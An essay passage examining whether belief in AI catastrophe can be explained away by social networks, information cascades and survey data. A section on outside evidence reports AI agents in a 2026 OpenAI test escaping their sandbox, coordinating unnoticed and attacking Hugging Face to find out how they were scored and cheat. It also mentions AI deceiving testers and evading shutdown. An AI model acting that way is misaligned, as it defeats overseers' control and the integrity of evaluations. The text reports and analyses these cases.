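Now an onlooker hears that all twenty have said yes. The strength of this evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A herd forms on yes about 75% of the time if yes is right and about 25% of the time if it is wrong, so the ratio is about 3. Twenty independent signals for yes would have a ratio of (0.7/0.3)^20, or about 23 million.

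Let the question be whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and suppose the onlooker starts at 10%.

| What the onlooker learns | Likelihood ratio | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent signals all say yes | About 23 million | Above 99.99% |
| A herd of twenty says yes | About 3 | About 25% |
| One independent signal says yes | About 2.3 | About 21% |
| Twenty people say yes who would have said it whatever the truth | 1 | 10% |

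The herd's agreement is slightly stronger evidence than one person's independent judgment. All of that evidence comes from the two people who started the herd, so it would be no stronger if the herd had twenty thousand members.

The onlooker may not know whether she is looking at a herd. Unanimity suggests that she is, because twenty independent people who are each right 70% of the time will all give the right answer in fewer than one case in a thousand. If she initially thought a herd and twenty independent judges equally likely, then after hearing twenty identical answers she should be almost sure that it was a herd, and the ratio would still be about 3. Unanimity could also mean that the evidence is so clear that nearly everyone reads it correctly. Critics are therefore right to find agreement in the AI risk community suspicious, but only to the extent that its members agree, and their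 estimates of the risk range from a few per cent to above 95%.

A cascade also depends on people hearing verdicts without reasons. In a wrong herd, about 70% of the followers privately hold evidence that the herd is wrong. If they described that evidence instead of just announcing yes, the group would soon discover the mistake. For the same reason, one public result against the herd, no stronger than a single private signal, is enough to make the next person with a contrary signal go against it. People who write long arguments about AI and criticise each other's are less likely to be caught in a pure cascade than people who exchange probabilities of doom. Whether believers did follow one another is a factual question for the next section.

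### What is left after the discount?

The lowest figure in the table is 10%, because undercutting evidence can only remove the support that the onlooker had added. To go below 10%, she would need a ratio below 1, which means evidence that people are more likely to agree on yes when the answer is no than when it is yes. That would be rebutting evidence, which a closely linked network doesn't provide.

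At 10%, she still holds AI risk belief, since a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is not negligible. Her belief would therefore survive even if a critic completely discounted the community's agreement. The critic would then have to ask where the 10% came from. If she took it from Ord, or absorbed it from friends who had read him, it should be discounted too, and she has to return to what she would have thought without their influence. For someone who starts at 0.1%, the community's agreement raises the figure only to about 0.3%, and in that case the number of people who agree might well determine whether she takes the risk seriously.

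How much confidence a believer should lose therefore depends on what her belief rested on. Suppose Leo also started out thinking catastrophe was 10% likely, then heard that twenty clever people were worried and assumed they had each judged independently. He became practically certain of catastrophe. When he learns that they were following one another, he should drop to about 25%, or back to 10% if they would have agreed whatever the truth was.

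Priya formed her belief by reading the arguments and finding them convincing, not by counting how many people held it. Arguments are harder for a critic to discount than testimony. Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most of what we believe comes from the word of others, and that we can discount someone's word if we think that person is biased. But if an engineer who calls every bridge unsafe gives you his calculations for one of them, you can still check them yourself or give them to another engineer. Likewise, Kahane says that someone who wants to reject Marx's claims about alienation has to find flaws in Marx's reasons for them.

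Priya does have to worry about her own checking. If everyone around her finds the arguments convincing, she may have found them convincing for that reason. Suppose her judgement is as good as that of the unprimed subjects in the pet therapy example, so that she finds an argument like this convincing 80% of the time if its conclusion is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Starting from 10%, she should reach about 31%. Now she learns something that implies a 50% chance that her friends would have convinced her whether or not the conclusion was true. Her being convinced is then only 1.5 times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false, down from 4 times, and her estimate falls to about 14%. If she became sure of their influence, she would return to 10%, though someone else could still assess the arguments.

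Her friends could also mislead her by showing her only one side, even if they didn't affect her judgement. She might assess every argument correctly and still be too worried, just as the policymakers in the tobacco model drew the wrong conclusion from genuine results. In that case she can correct the problem by reading the other side, without first deciding how far to trust herself.

Doubt about Priya's judgement weakens some parts of her case more than others. According to Kahane, a belief's origins matter most where people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. If Priya has read that an AI system deceived its testers in an experiment, her friends' influence gives her little reason to doubt that it happened. It gives her much more reason to doubt her sense that all the evidence together makes catastrophe 30% likely rather than 3%, because she can't derive that figure from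 anything and may have picked it up from the people around her.

Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, rebuilds the evolutionary argument on the view that a person's confidence should match how reliable she has reason to expect her judgement to be. On that view, she may have to revise her confidence a lot, but she still has to use her judgement to estimate her reliability. If she distrusted all her judgement, she could not assess the evidence about her friends either. Vavova admits that it is hard to say exactly what counts as independent of a disputed belief, and that evidence of error is sometimes so general that a person can't correct for it.

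The same doubt can also raise an estimate. Kahane warns that anyone who points to an off-track influence on an opponent's belief should first rule out a similar influence on her own. Suppose a computer scientist also starts at 10%, reads the same arguments as Priya with the same skill, and finds them unconvincing, so her estimate falls to about 3%. If she then learns there was an even chance that her sceptical colleagues would have led her to reject the arguments however good they were, she should raise her estimate to about 7%.

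## What is known about the networks behind belief and disbelief in AI risk?

Nobody appears to have recorded who persuaded whom to worry, or not to worry, about AI. The nearest substitute is a record of who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compiled one for AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers concentrate on very capable systems, deceptive behaviour and existential risk, while ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as bias.

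### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper purely safety or purely ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

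Their author network links two people if they have written a paper together. It excludes anyone with only one paper in the collection, which leaves 4,564 people. Homophily, the share of links that join two people of the same kind, was 83.1%. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with each other, and ethics researchers had 68.2%.

In a network with these figures, about 47 of every 100 links join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join a researcher from each field. If the same people had picked their co-authors without regard to field, about 51 of every 100 links would have been within one field, rather than 83.

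The divide is real, but 83.1% probably overstates it. The three percentages are consistent only if every link is one of those three kinds, yet 51% of the people in the network have mixed records. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these people out or assigned each to one side. Either way, the figure doesn't show many of the people who work on both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1% of these chains. They take this as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, because a few prolific authors would connect almost any two groups drawn from the network. Distances are better evidence of a gap between the fields. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics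 pairs are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

The study has a more basic limitation for the argument from network structure. Step 2 says that the AI risk community is tightly connected, and the Zollman effect depends on how many links a group has, which homophily does not measure. A ring of safety researchers who each worked only with two others in the ring would have a homophily of 100% but very few links.

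The study also leaves out the other 94% of the conference papers, so it can't show whether safety researchers are cut off from the rest of AI research. Its labels describe topics rather than beliefs. Someone who writes about reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, may think the chance of extinction is zero.

Even a complete record of co-authorship would leave out most of what a critic needs. Two people may write a paper together because they already agreed. Priya may never write a paper with the friend who introduced her to AI risk at a conference. Roytburg and Miller say that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the fields.

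### How people join, and who pays

Ahmed and co-authors (2024) studied four of the community's shared activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "AI safety epistemic community", in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

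They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people debate the future of AI. She chooses a career based on these discussions and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads research papers posted on those forums. By then, her friends, her career advice and much of her reading have come from the same community.

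This is closer than co-authorship to what a critic needs, because it describes a route by which a belief could spread. But the student might also have been convinced because the book's arguments were good. Ahmed and co-authors chose to describe one community in depth and leave parallel ones aside, so their study doesn't show whether student groups and forums shape their members' opinions more than a university department or an AI company does.

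Ahmed and co-authors also describe a sudden influx of money. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, part of the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, funded many organisations, research projects and individuals connected with these ideas. They say the grants strengthened the community and widened its influence. The fund dissolved within the year, after the exchange went bankrupt, but they found the community "still going strong".

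So the belief didn't depend on that one funder, although the grants may have had lasting effects. To measure how concentrated the funding is, we would need each funder's share of the total, including what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Even then, the figure wouldn't show that money changed anyone's mind, since a grant may just let someone who is already worried work on the problem full time. That would still make worried people more visible, which is a reason not to judge how common the belief is by how often we hear it.

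### Left out or distrusted?

In a 2020 paper, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguished epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. People in a bubble don't hear some relevant voices, often just because of who their friends are and what they read. People in an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders. Hearing the missing arguments can burst a bubble, but members of an echo chamber may dismiss the same arguments because of who is making them.

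Co-authorship data can show omission at most, because researchers who never work together may still read and respect each other. Roytburg and Miller describe the quarrel between the fields as two complaints. One is that work on existential risk diverts talent and money from people AI already harms, and the other is that AI ethics recommendations are often too vague for engineers to use. Someone could make either complaint and still trust the other side's findings.

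Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes the online debate as increasingly tribal, with each side calling the other "doomers" or "accelerationists". But in Field's survey of AI experts, only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. This suggests that most outsiders don't regard safety researchers with contempt. A critic would need evidence that the AI risk community distrusts outsiders to call it an echo chamber.

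### Is there a consensus to explain?

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, contacted a much larger group, researchers with AI papers on a preprint server. Field emailed a smaller group, mostly authors from one major conference.

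| Survey | Invited, and response rate | Question or statement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | 19,874, 10% | How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516, 7.6% | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |
| Field | 1,090, 10% | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% agreed |

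The first two results are compatible, because the first is about the probability of catastrophe and the second is about priorities. Even in the AI Impacts survey, more respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%). If we add these to existential risk, the total is still at most about 10%.

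Low response rates make it hard to say how common the belief is. In the AI Impacts survey, 1,489 people answered some version of the extinction question, and 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%. That is about 760 people, or 4% of those invited. The share among everyone invited would be that low only if all those who didn't answer put the risk below 10%, which is unlikely. Still, the survey is better evidence that hundreds of published researchers hold the belief than that half of all published researchers do. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 7.6% response rate, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited.

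Critics also object to who asks the question and how. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the 2023 round in the context of effective altruism's growing focus on AI. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it.

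The criticism about wording has some merit. Respondents to AI Impacts gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. If a change of wording can move a forecast by 56 years, we shouldn't read much into the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction. The median answer doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but people tend to give round numbers. Since 51% gave at least 10%, the median would have fallen below 10% if only two in every hundred respondents had switched to a lower figure.

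Other surveys ask about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute questions experts and experienced forecasters, then checks how accurate they were. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the institute asked in late spring 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The article itself concludes that AI will "probably not" kill us all, but that the odds remain worryingly high. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a catastrophe could mean, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so someone could agree with all 18 judgements and still think extinction impossible.

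These surveys don't show a consensus on how large the risk is. Half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey put it below 10%, while about a quarter put it at 25% or more. They also disagreed about what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

There may be wider agreement that the risk is more than negligible, though this depends on what probability counts as negligible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

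This makes the network account harder to apply, because if close ties within one community explain AI risk belief, we need another explanation for researchers outside that community who hold it. They may have picked up the idea indirectly from its members or thought of it themselves. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, at least, don't simply repeat what insiders tell them. Portfolio reports that they expect much less progress, in their median forecast, than the heads of leading AI companies do.

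A critic could reply that the strength of concern at the core is the thing to explain. Field found that safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than others with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But very few safety researchers took part (their averages are consistent with a group of seven), and most came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. People who think the risk is exaggerated are also unlikely to take a job reducing it, so we would expect some gap even if nobody had influenced anybody.

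### Why does familiarity go with concern?

Field also found that people who knew more about AI safety tended to worry more. One of the survey's test terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Respondents who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

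The pattern was clearer for the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising systems that become more capable than people. Of those who knew the term fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

Field suggests that many sceptics may not know the literature. If the arguments are good, people who read them will become more worried, which would produce this pattern. But the survey would look the same if the arguments were poor and people picked up their worries from friends who discuss them, because those who spent the most time with such friends would learn the most vocabulary and become the most worried. It would also look the same if people who were already worried went looking for something to read.

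Knowing a term is a poor measure of whether someone has considered the reasons behind it. In Field's sample, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, but only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. So at least three respondents in ten accepted something close to the idea without knowing the term even fairly well. The vocabulary test partly measures contact with people who use the vocabulary.

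Sceptics could use the same kind of evidence. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning, so a sceptic could argue, with no better justification, that people worry because they don't understand how AI systems work.

Field also ran a small experiment, giving each participant one of four passages at random. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Afterwards people seemed slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and only 87 participants reached the final part of the survey. This is some evidence that a few pages of argument don't quickly convert AI experts, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a year spent reading or among worried friends.

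### Do sceptics have networks too?

People who dismiss the risk also have employers, funders and close colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about the risks of AI. In Field's survey, people in industry were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Their salaries often depend on building AI systems, and they work with others in the same position. A critic who treats a safety fellowship as a reason to distrust its members' opinions should treat a job at an AI company the same way.

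AI companies employ people on both sides. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

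The interviews also show how a network can make a belief look more common than it is. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made them, found people through its own contacts, so the number of worried insiders a viewer hears partly reflects whom Palisade knows. Palisade admits that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

AI ethics researchers are the only other group for which large-scale network data exist, and they keep to themselves almost as much as safety researchers do. But many of them dispute the priority of extinction risk, not its probability, so they are a poor substitute for a network of sceptics. Company researchers would be a better substitute, though they are becoming harder to study because AI companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

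Co-authorship links don't show how people in AI safety or AI ethics formed their beliefs, so separation alone isn't enough to discredit either group's agreement. If it were, the argument would count against both groups about equally. The data therefore give no reason to move from one group's view to the other's.

### Evidence from outside the community

Some recent evidence about AI risk comes from incidents, so it doesn't depend on the opinions of people who worry about AI. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. SMARTmania reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.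 According to Insider.gr, the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know this was happening, and other companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) connects the attack with what "AI doomers have worried about for a long time". The investigators also work on AI safety, so a critic might question how they interpreted the agents' motives. But the break-in happened regardless of what anyone believed about AI risk, so unlike a friend's opinion, it can't be the result of people following one another.

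A break-in by agents trying to cheat on a test is still a long way from human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived. If an AI system could devastate the world's institutions, something else would still have to eliminate the survivors. The break-in also doesn't show that people will permanently lose control of AI, which would be comparably bad.

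The attack is evidence that some of the steps that could lead to such an outcome are possible, since AI agents coordinated and did things their developers hadn't authorised, and that developers may not notice in time. Suppose someone thinks an incident like this was 90% likely if AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, and 60% likely if it won't, because careless testing could produce one either way. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so if she started with a 10% probability of catastrophe, she should move to about 14%.

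The AI Impacts respondents gave their answers about a year and a half before the attack, so the attack can't explain their median of 10%, though it may have influenced later polls. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. In it, 30% found it very plausible, and 33% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small, and the survey can't show whether anyone had changed their mind.

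The general public has heard the warnings too. A Politico survey of 2,064 American adults in mid-September, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk. Most of these people have presumably never met an AI safety researcher. But several current and former Anthropic employees had warned in the news just before the poll that AI could kill everyone, so some respondents may have been repeating what they had just heard from members of the AI safety community.

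## What evidence would a network-based debunking need?

To debunk belief in AI risk by pointing to a network, a critic has to show that the community would probably have come to believe in the risk even if it were negligible. Nobody can rerun history with harmless AI, so the evidence has to be indirect. Six kinds of evidence would help, though any of them could turn out to favour the community instead. We can test a community of sceptics in the same way, by asking whether they would have dismissed the risk even if it were serious.

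### A dated record of who learned what from whom

A useful record would show when each person first heard about AI risk, who told them, what they then read, and how their estimate of the risk changed at each stage. Some of this evidence probably survives in dated forum posts, fellowship application forms, and old emails that people could share. Interviews are less reliable, because someone who was first convinced by friends, but now finds the arguments strong, may remember the arguments as what convinced them.

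The record also has to include people who encountered the community and left unconvinced. If the critic counts only those who ended up worried, the community will look unanimous whatever happened inside it. The critic could instead start from a list made before anyone's opinion was known, such as everyone who attended a certain conference in 2015.

The critic's case would be stronger if most of the beliefs traced back to a few people, and if most people's estimates rose soon after they met a believer and before they had read much. It would be weaker if many people became worried before they knew any believers, or came to the belief by unrelated routes. Gebru's story about Bengio is a claim of this kind, and letters or drafts from the months before he talked to Tegmark could support or undermine it.

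### Did friends persuade each other or choose each other?

Even a perfect record of dates would not by itself show whether one person influenced another. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with a parent's question, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Joey's friend Ian might say yes because Joey's example would inspire him. But they may have become friends because they both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because they both love roller coasters and the same taste for thrills draws them to bridges. They may also be on a bridge that is collapsing, where jumping is safer than staying.

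Holding Joey back would help keep Ian on the bridge if Ian copies him, but not if they simply have the same tastes.

Priya and the friend who told her about AI risk could agree for any of these reasons. He may have persuaded her, they may have become friends because they both like speculative arguments, or they may both have read the same report of an AI system misbehaving. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls the last possibility environmental confounding, meaning that friends also tend to share experiences that affect them both. A debunker has to take it especially seriously because the shared experience may be of a real danger, as it is for the two friends on the collapsing bridge.

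A small example shows why dates don't settle whether a belief spread from friend to friend. Suppose half the new students at a university enjoy speculative arguments and half don't. Of those who do, 40% become worried about AI during their first year, compared with 10% of the others. Nobody influences anybody else. Each new student has one friend in the year above, who always shares their taste in arguments and had the same chance of becoming worried in their own first year.

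A student whose older friend is worried has a 34% chance of becoming worried too, compared with 22% if the friend isn't worried. The friend's worry came first, but it had no effect on hers. It predicts hers only because it is evidence that they both enjoy speculative arguments. An observer who couldn't see that taste would think worry was passing from older students to younger ones.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that this problem is general. If hidden traits affect both who becomes friends and what people go on to do, researchers can't separate influence from selection by observation alone without strong assumptions about how each works. Measuring more traits helps only if they include the ones that matter. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a careful study of how users of a messaging service adopted another online product. The study compared people who were alike on 46 measured characteristics, but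 some unmeasured characteristic could still have accounted for part of the apparent influence.

Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler proposed a test for influence that uses one-sided friendships. If Ian calls Joey a friend but Joey doesn't call Ian one, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while the effect of shared tastes should be the same in both directions. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found a difference between the two directions. The test can fail when the people others name as friends differ systematically from the people who name them. Such differences are likely in AI safety, where well-known writers have many readers they have never met.

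In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty called the reflection problem. Someone who sees a man and his mirror image move together can't tell from the movements alone which one is causing the other. If a reading group's average estimate is 20% and most members give estimates near 20%, the group may have pulled its members towards the average, or the average may reflect what each member already thought. As Shalizi and Thomas summarise Manski's result, researchers generally can't tell from data on groups how much a group affects its members unless they make strong assumptions, and sometimes they can't even then.

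Defenders of the community can make the opposite mistake and take copying for a shared predisposition. Suppose science-fiction readers mostly befriend each other, and worry about AI spreads only by copying. The worry may by chance take hold among them and die out elsewhere. It would then look as if reading science fiction predisposed people to worry. Shalizi and Thomas produced a pattern like this in a simulation.

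Better study designs can separate selection from social influence. Researchers could ask several thousand computing students about their interests and their views on AI before any of them joined a safety group, then ask again every year. If those who later joined were already much more worried than their classmates, selection would explain a good part of the gap between members and non-members. Researchers could still be wrong about the rest, because traits they didn't measure might affect both who joins and whose views change.

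Random assignment would provide stronger evidence. Suppose an AI safety fellowship has 200 suitable applicants for 100 places and chooses between them by lottery. The winners and losers would start out about equally sympathetic to concerns about AI risk, so if the winners are much more worried than the losers a year later, the fellowship probably caused the difference. But a fellowship provides both arguments and friends. To find out which mattered, the organisers could give some of the losers the same reading list to work through alone. If these readers became as worried as the fellows, the friends weren't needed to produce that level of worry.

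If a lottery is impossible, good records of how ties formed may be enough. Shalizi and Thomas show that a researcher can measure influence if she observes every trait that shaped the ties, even if she doesn't know everything that shapes the beliefs. A fellowship that sorted people into discussion groups using only their application forms would have those traits on file.

None of these designs shows what would have happened if the risk were negligible. A further experiment could come closer by giving some groups an equally polished case for a danger that specialists know to be tiny, then telling them the truth afterwards. If the groups accepted that danger as readily as they accept AI risk, the critic would have direct evidence that this way of forming beliefs is a poor guide to the truth. If they found the flaws in the case, that would count in the community's favour.

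### Does the model make the right kind of mistake?

The critic claims that belief in AI risk is a false alarm, so the model has to produce lasting false alarms under conditions that hold in the AI-risk community. Zollman's 2007 model is a poor choice because its groups hardly ever settle permanently on a bad option. Assaad's model, in which agents share only their verdicts, is a better choice. Information cascade models are also better, as is the tobacco model, in which someone filters the evidence.

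The evidence a critic needs depends on which model she uses. To apply Assaad's model, she could sample posts and conversations and count how often people pass on only a probability and how often they give reasons or data. She would also need to know whether listeners count the same opinion twice. An experimenter could test this by telling people that three of their friends' estimates all came from one report and seeing whether they then give those estimates less weight.

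To apply the tobacco model, a debunker could collect alarming and reassuring experiments of similar quality and compare how widely each was read and cited, much as Greenberg did for muscle disease. Her case would be stronger if reassuring results tended to drop out of circulation. If both kinds circulated about equally, or if most discussion consisted of arguments and criticism of them, these models would be a poor fit. Šešelja points out that models have usually represented scientific communication as a simple exchange of results, while philosophers have often stressed mutual criticism. She counts adding that criticism to a model as part of process validation, a step towards a causal how-possibly explanation.

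Groups that share only verdicts can overestimate or underestimate a risk. The critic therefore also has to find something that pushed this group towards overestimating AI risk, such as unrepresentative early evidence, a persuasive founder, or funders who rewarded alarm.

### Can the model predict what it hasn't seen?

A simulation with enough adjustable settings can often reproduce a pattern its designer already knows about. It is more impressive if the designer adjusts the settings to fit one part of the data and the simulation then predicts another part.

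*Testing, not presuming, adequacy* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a simulation can fail such a test even when the calibration method works. The researchers modelled a Japanese market for second-hand luxury goods with about 42,000 buyers. They split the market into four segments by whether people bought in shops or online and whether they lived in Japan or abroad. Each simulated buyer picks a set of brands independently of other buyers, and two brands are linked if the same people buy both.

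The researchers first tested their method on artificial data generated from known settings, and it mostly recovered those settings. In all four parts of the market, however, the network of real purchases lay outside the range that the simulation normally produced, at 1.6 to 1.8 times the distance they had set as the limit. The most persistent failure was in how expensive the purchased brands were on average. They added a setting to correct this, which reduced the distance to between 1.1 and 1.5 times the limit, still too far in every part. Finally, they checked two statistics they hadn't used to fit or repair the model. The model reproduced one well but not the other, which measures how much buyers differ in the number of brands they buy.

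A critic's model of AI risk belief could fail in the same way, recovering the right settings from simulated communities but not reproducing the real one. The luxury market study is also a limited example, because it tested its model on held-back statistics about the same purchases, which is easier than predicting later ones, and because its buyers don't influence each other.

Still, that second limit suggests that the critic could begin with a model in which everyone makes up her own mind. If that model already reproduced who is worried and who isn't, the network would have little left to explain. If it failed, the missing factor might be influence, but it might also be something else. Shao and colleagues conclude only that their model lacks either interaction between buyers or something that makes some people buy more widely than others.

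*Temporal Network Epistemology* comes closer to influence, because it runs the bandit model on contacts recorded among real people over 110 days. Links weaken and eventually vanish unless people are in touch again. This produced outcomes that don't arise in the usual fixed networks. Some agents remained uninformed, groups that had lost touch settled on different answers, and sometimes a community reached agreement only because its contacts changed. So a critic who used a single map of who knows whom in AI safety might get the wrong result. But the study simulated people's beliefs, so it can't show whether the model predicts what real people come to think.

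For AI risk, the critic would need dated records of people's contacts and beliefs. She might fit a model to records from 2015 to 2022, then use it to predict whose estimates of the risk would rise between 2023 and 2026, and by how much. Another researcher would predict the same changes from people's earlier interests and reading, without using their contacts. The critic's explanation would gain support if her model did clearly better, particularly for people whose contacts and interests led to different predictions. If information about contacts didn't improve the predictions, that would count against the network explanation.

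If a model passed, the critic could run it again with the evidence people would have seen if the risk were negligible, and check whether they would still have believed in it. Someone has to decide what that evidence would be, and believers and sceptics may disagree. A believer might say that fewer AI systems would have deceived their testers, while a sceptic might say that the tests would have had the same results because they reveal little about extinction.

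### Do believers change their minds when results go against them?

A person who would worry more after learning that an AI system had deceived its testers should worry at least slightly less after learning that it had not. Someone whose worry rises either way isn't responding to the result. The simplest way to check is to ask people in advance which results would change their estimates and by how much, and then compare their answers with how their estimates change when they see the results.

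*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the best attempt at this so far. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, who had outstanding records on short-term questions, and two subject experts. All the sceptics had previously put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

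The participants debated online and in video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. They also forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

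One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group said they would worry less if several more years passed without such a demonstration. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only slightly on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

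These believers did name evidence that would reassure them, which counts against the idea that nothing could. But a promise to change one's mind is easy to make, and nobody can fully check this one until 2030. A committed debunker should want to repeat the exercise with shorter deadlines, for sceptics as well as believers. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an obvious opportunity to ask whether people who said they were waiting for demonstrations have changed their views at all.

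During the project, six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. Those three were responding to good news, but about society's reaction to AI rather than AI's behaviour. This is weak evidence about the wider community, because the participants were few and were chosen partly for being good at discussing their views.

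The two sides converged little, even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. A critic might say this shows immunity to evidence, but if so, it shows it in both sides. Stubbornness is also common among scholars who try to settle a dispute together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of those surveyed said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

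The two groups also disagreed less about whether AI would go badly than about when. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. An explanation of why one community fears AI and another doesn't also has to explain why both groups were worried about the longer term.

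A network critic should be most interested in the finding that, in each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether the participants' own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take a change among their peers as a sign that important new information had come out, but their data can't rule out simple conformity. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by telling participants that their peers had changed their minds, then later revealing that no new information had prompted the change. Participants who had only been inferring new information should then return to their earlier views.

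### How accurate have their forecasts been?

If people who worry about AI had a worse record than outsiders on questions that have since been settled, the critic would have independent evidence against their judgement. A better record would support their judgement.

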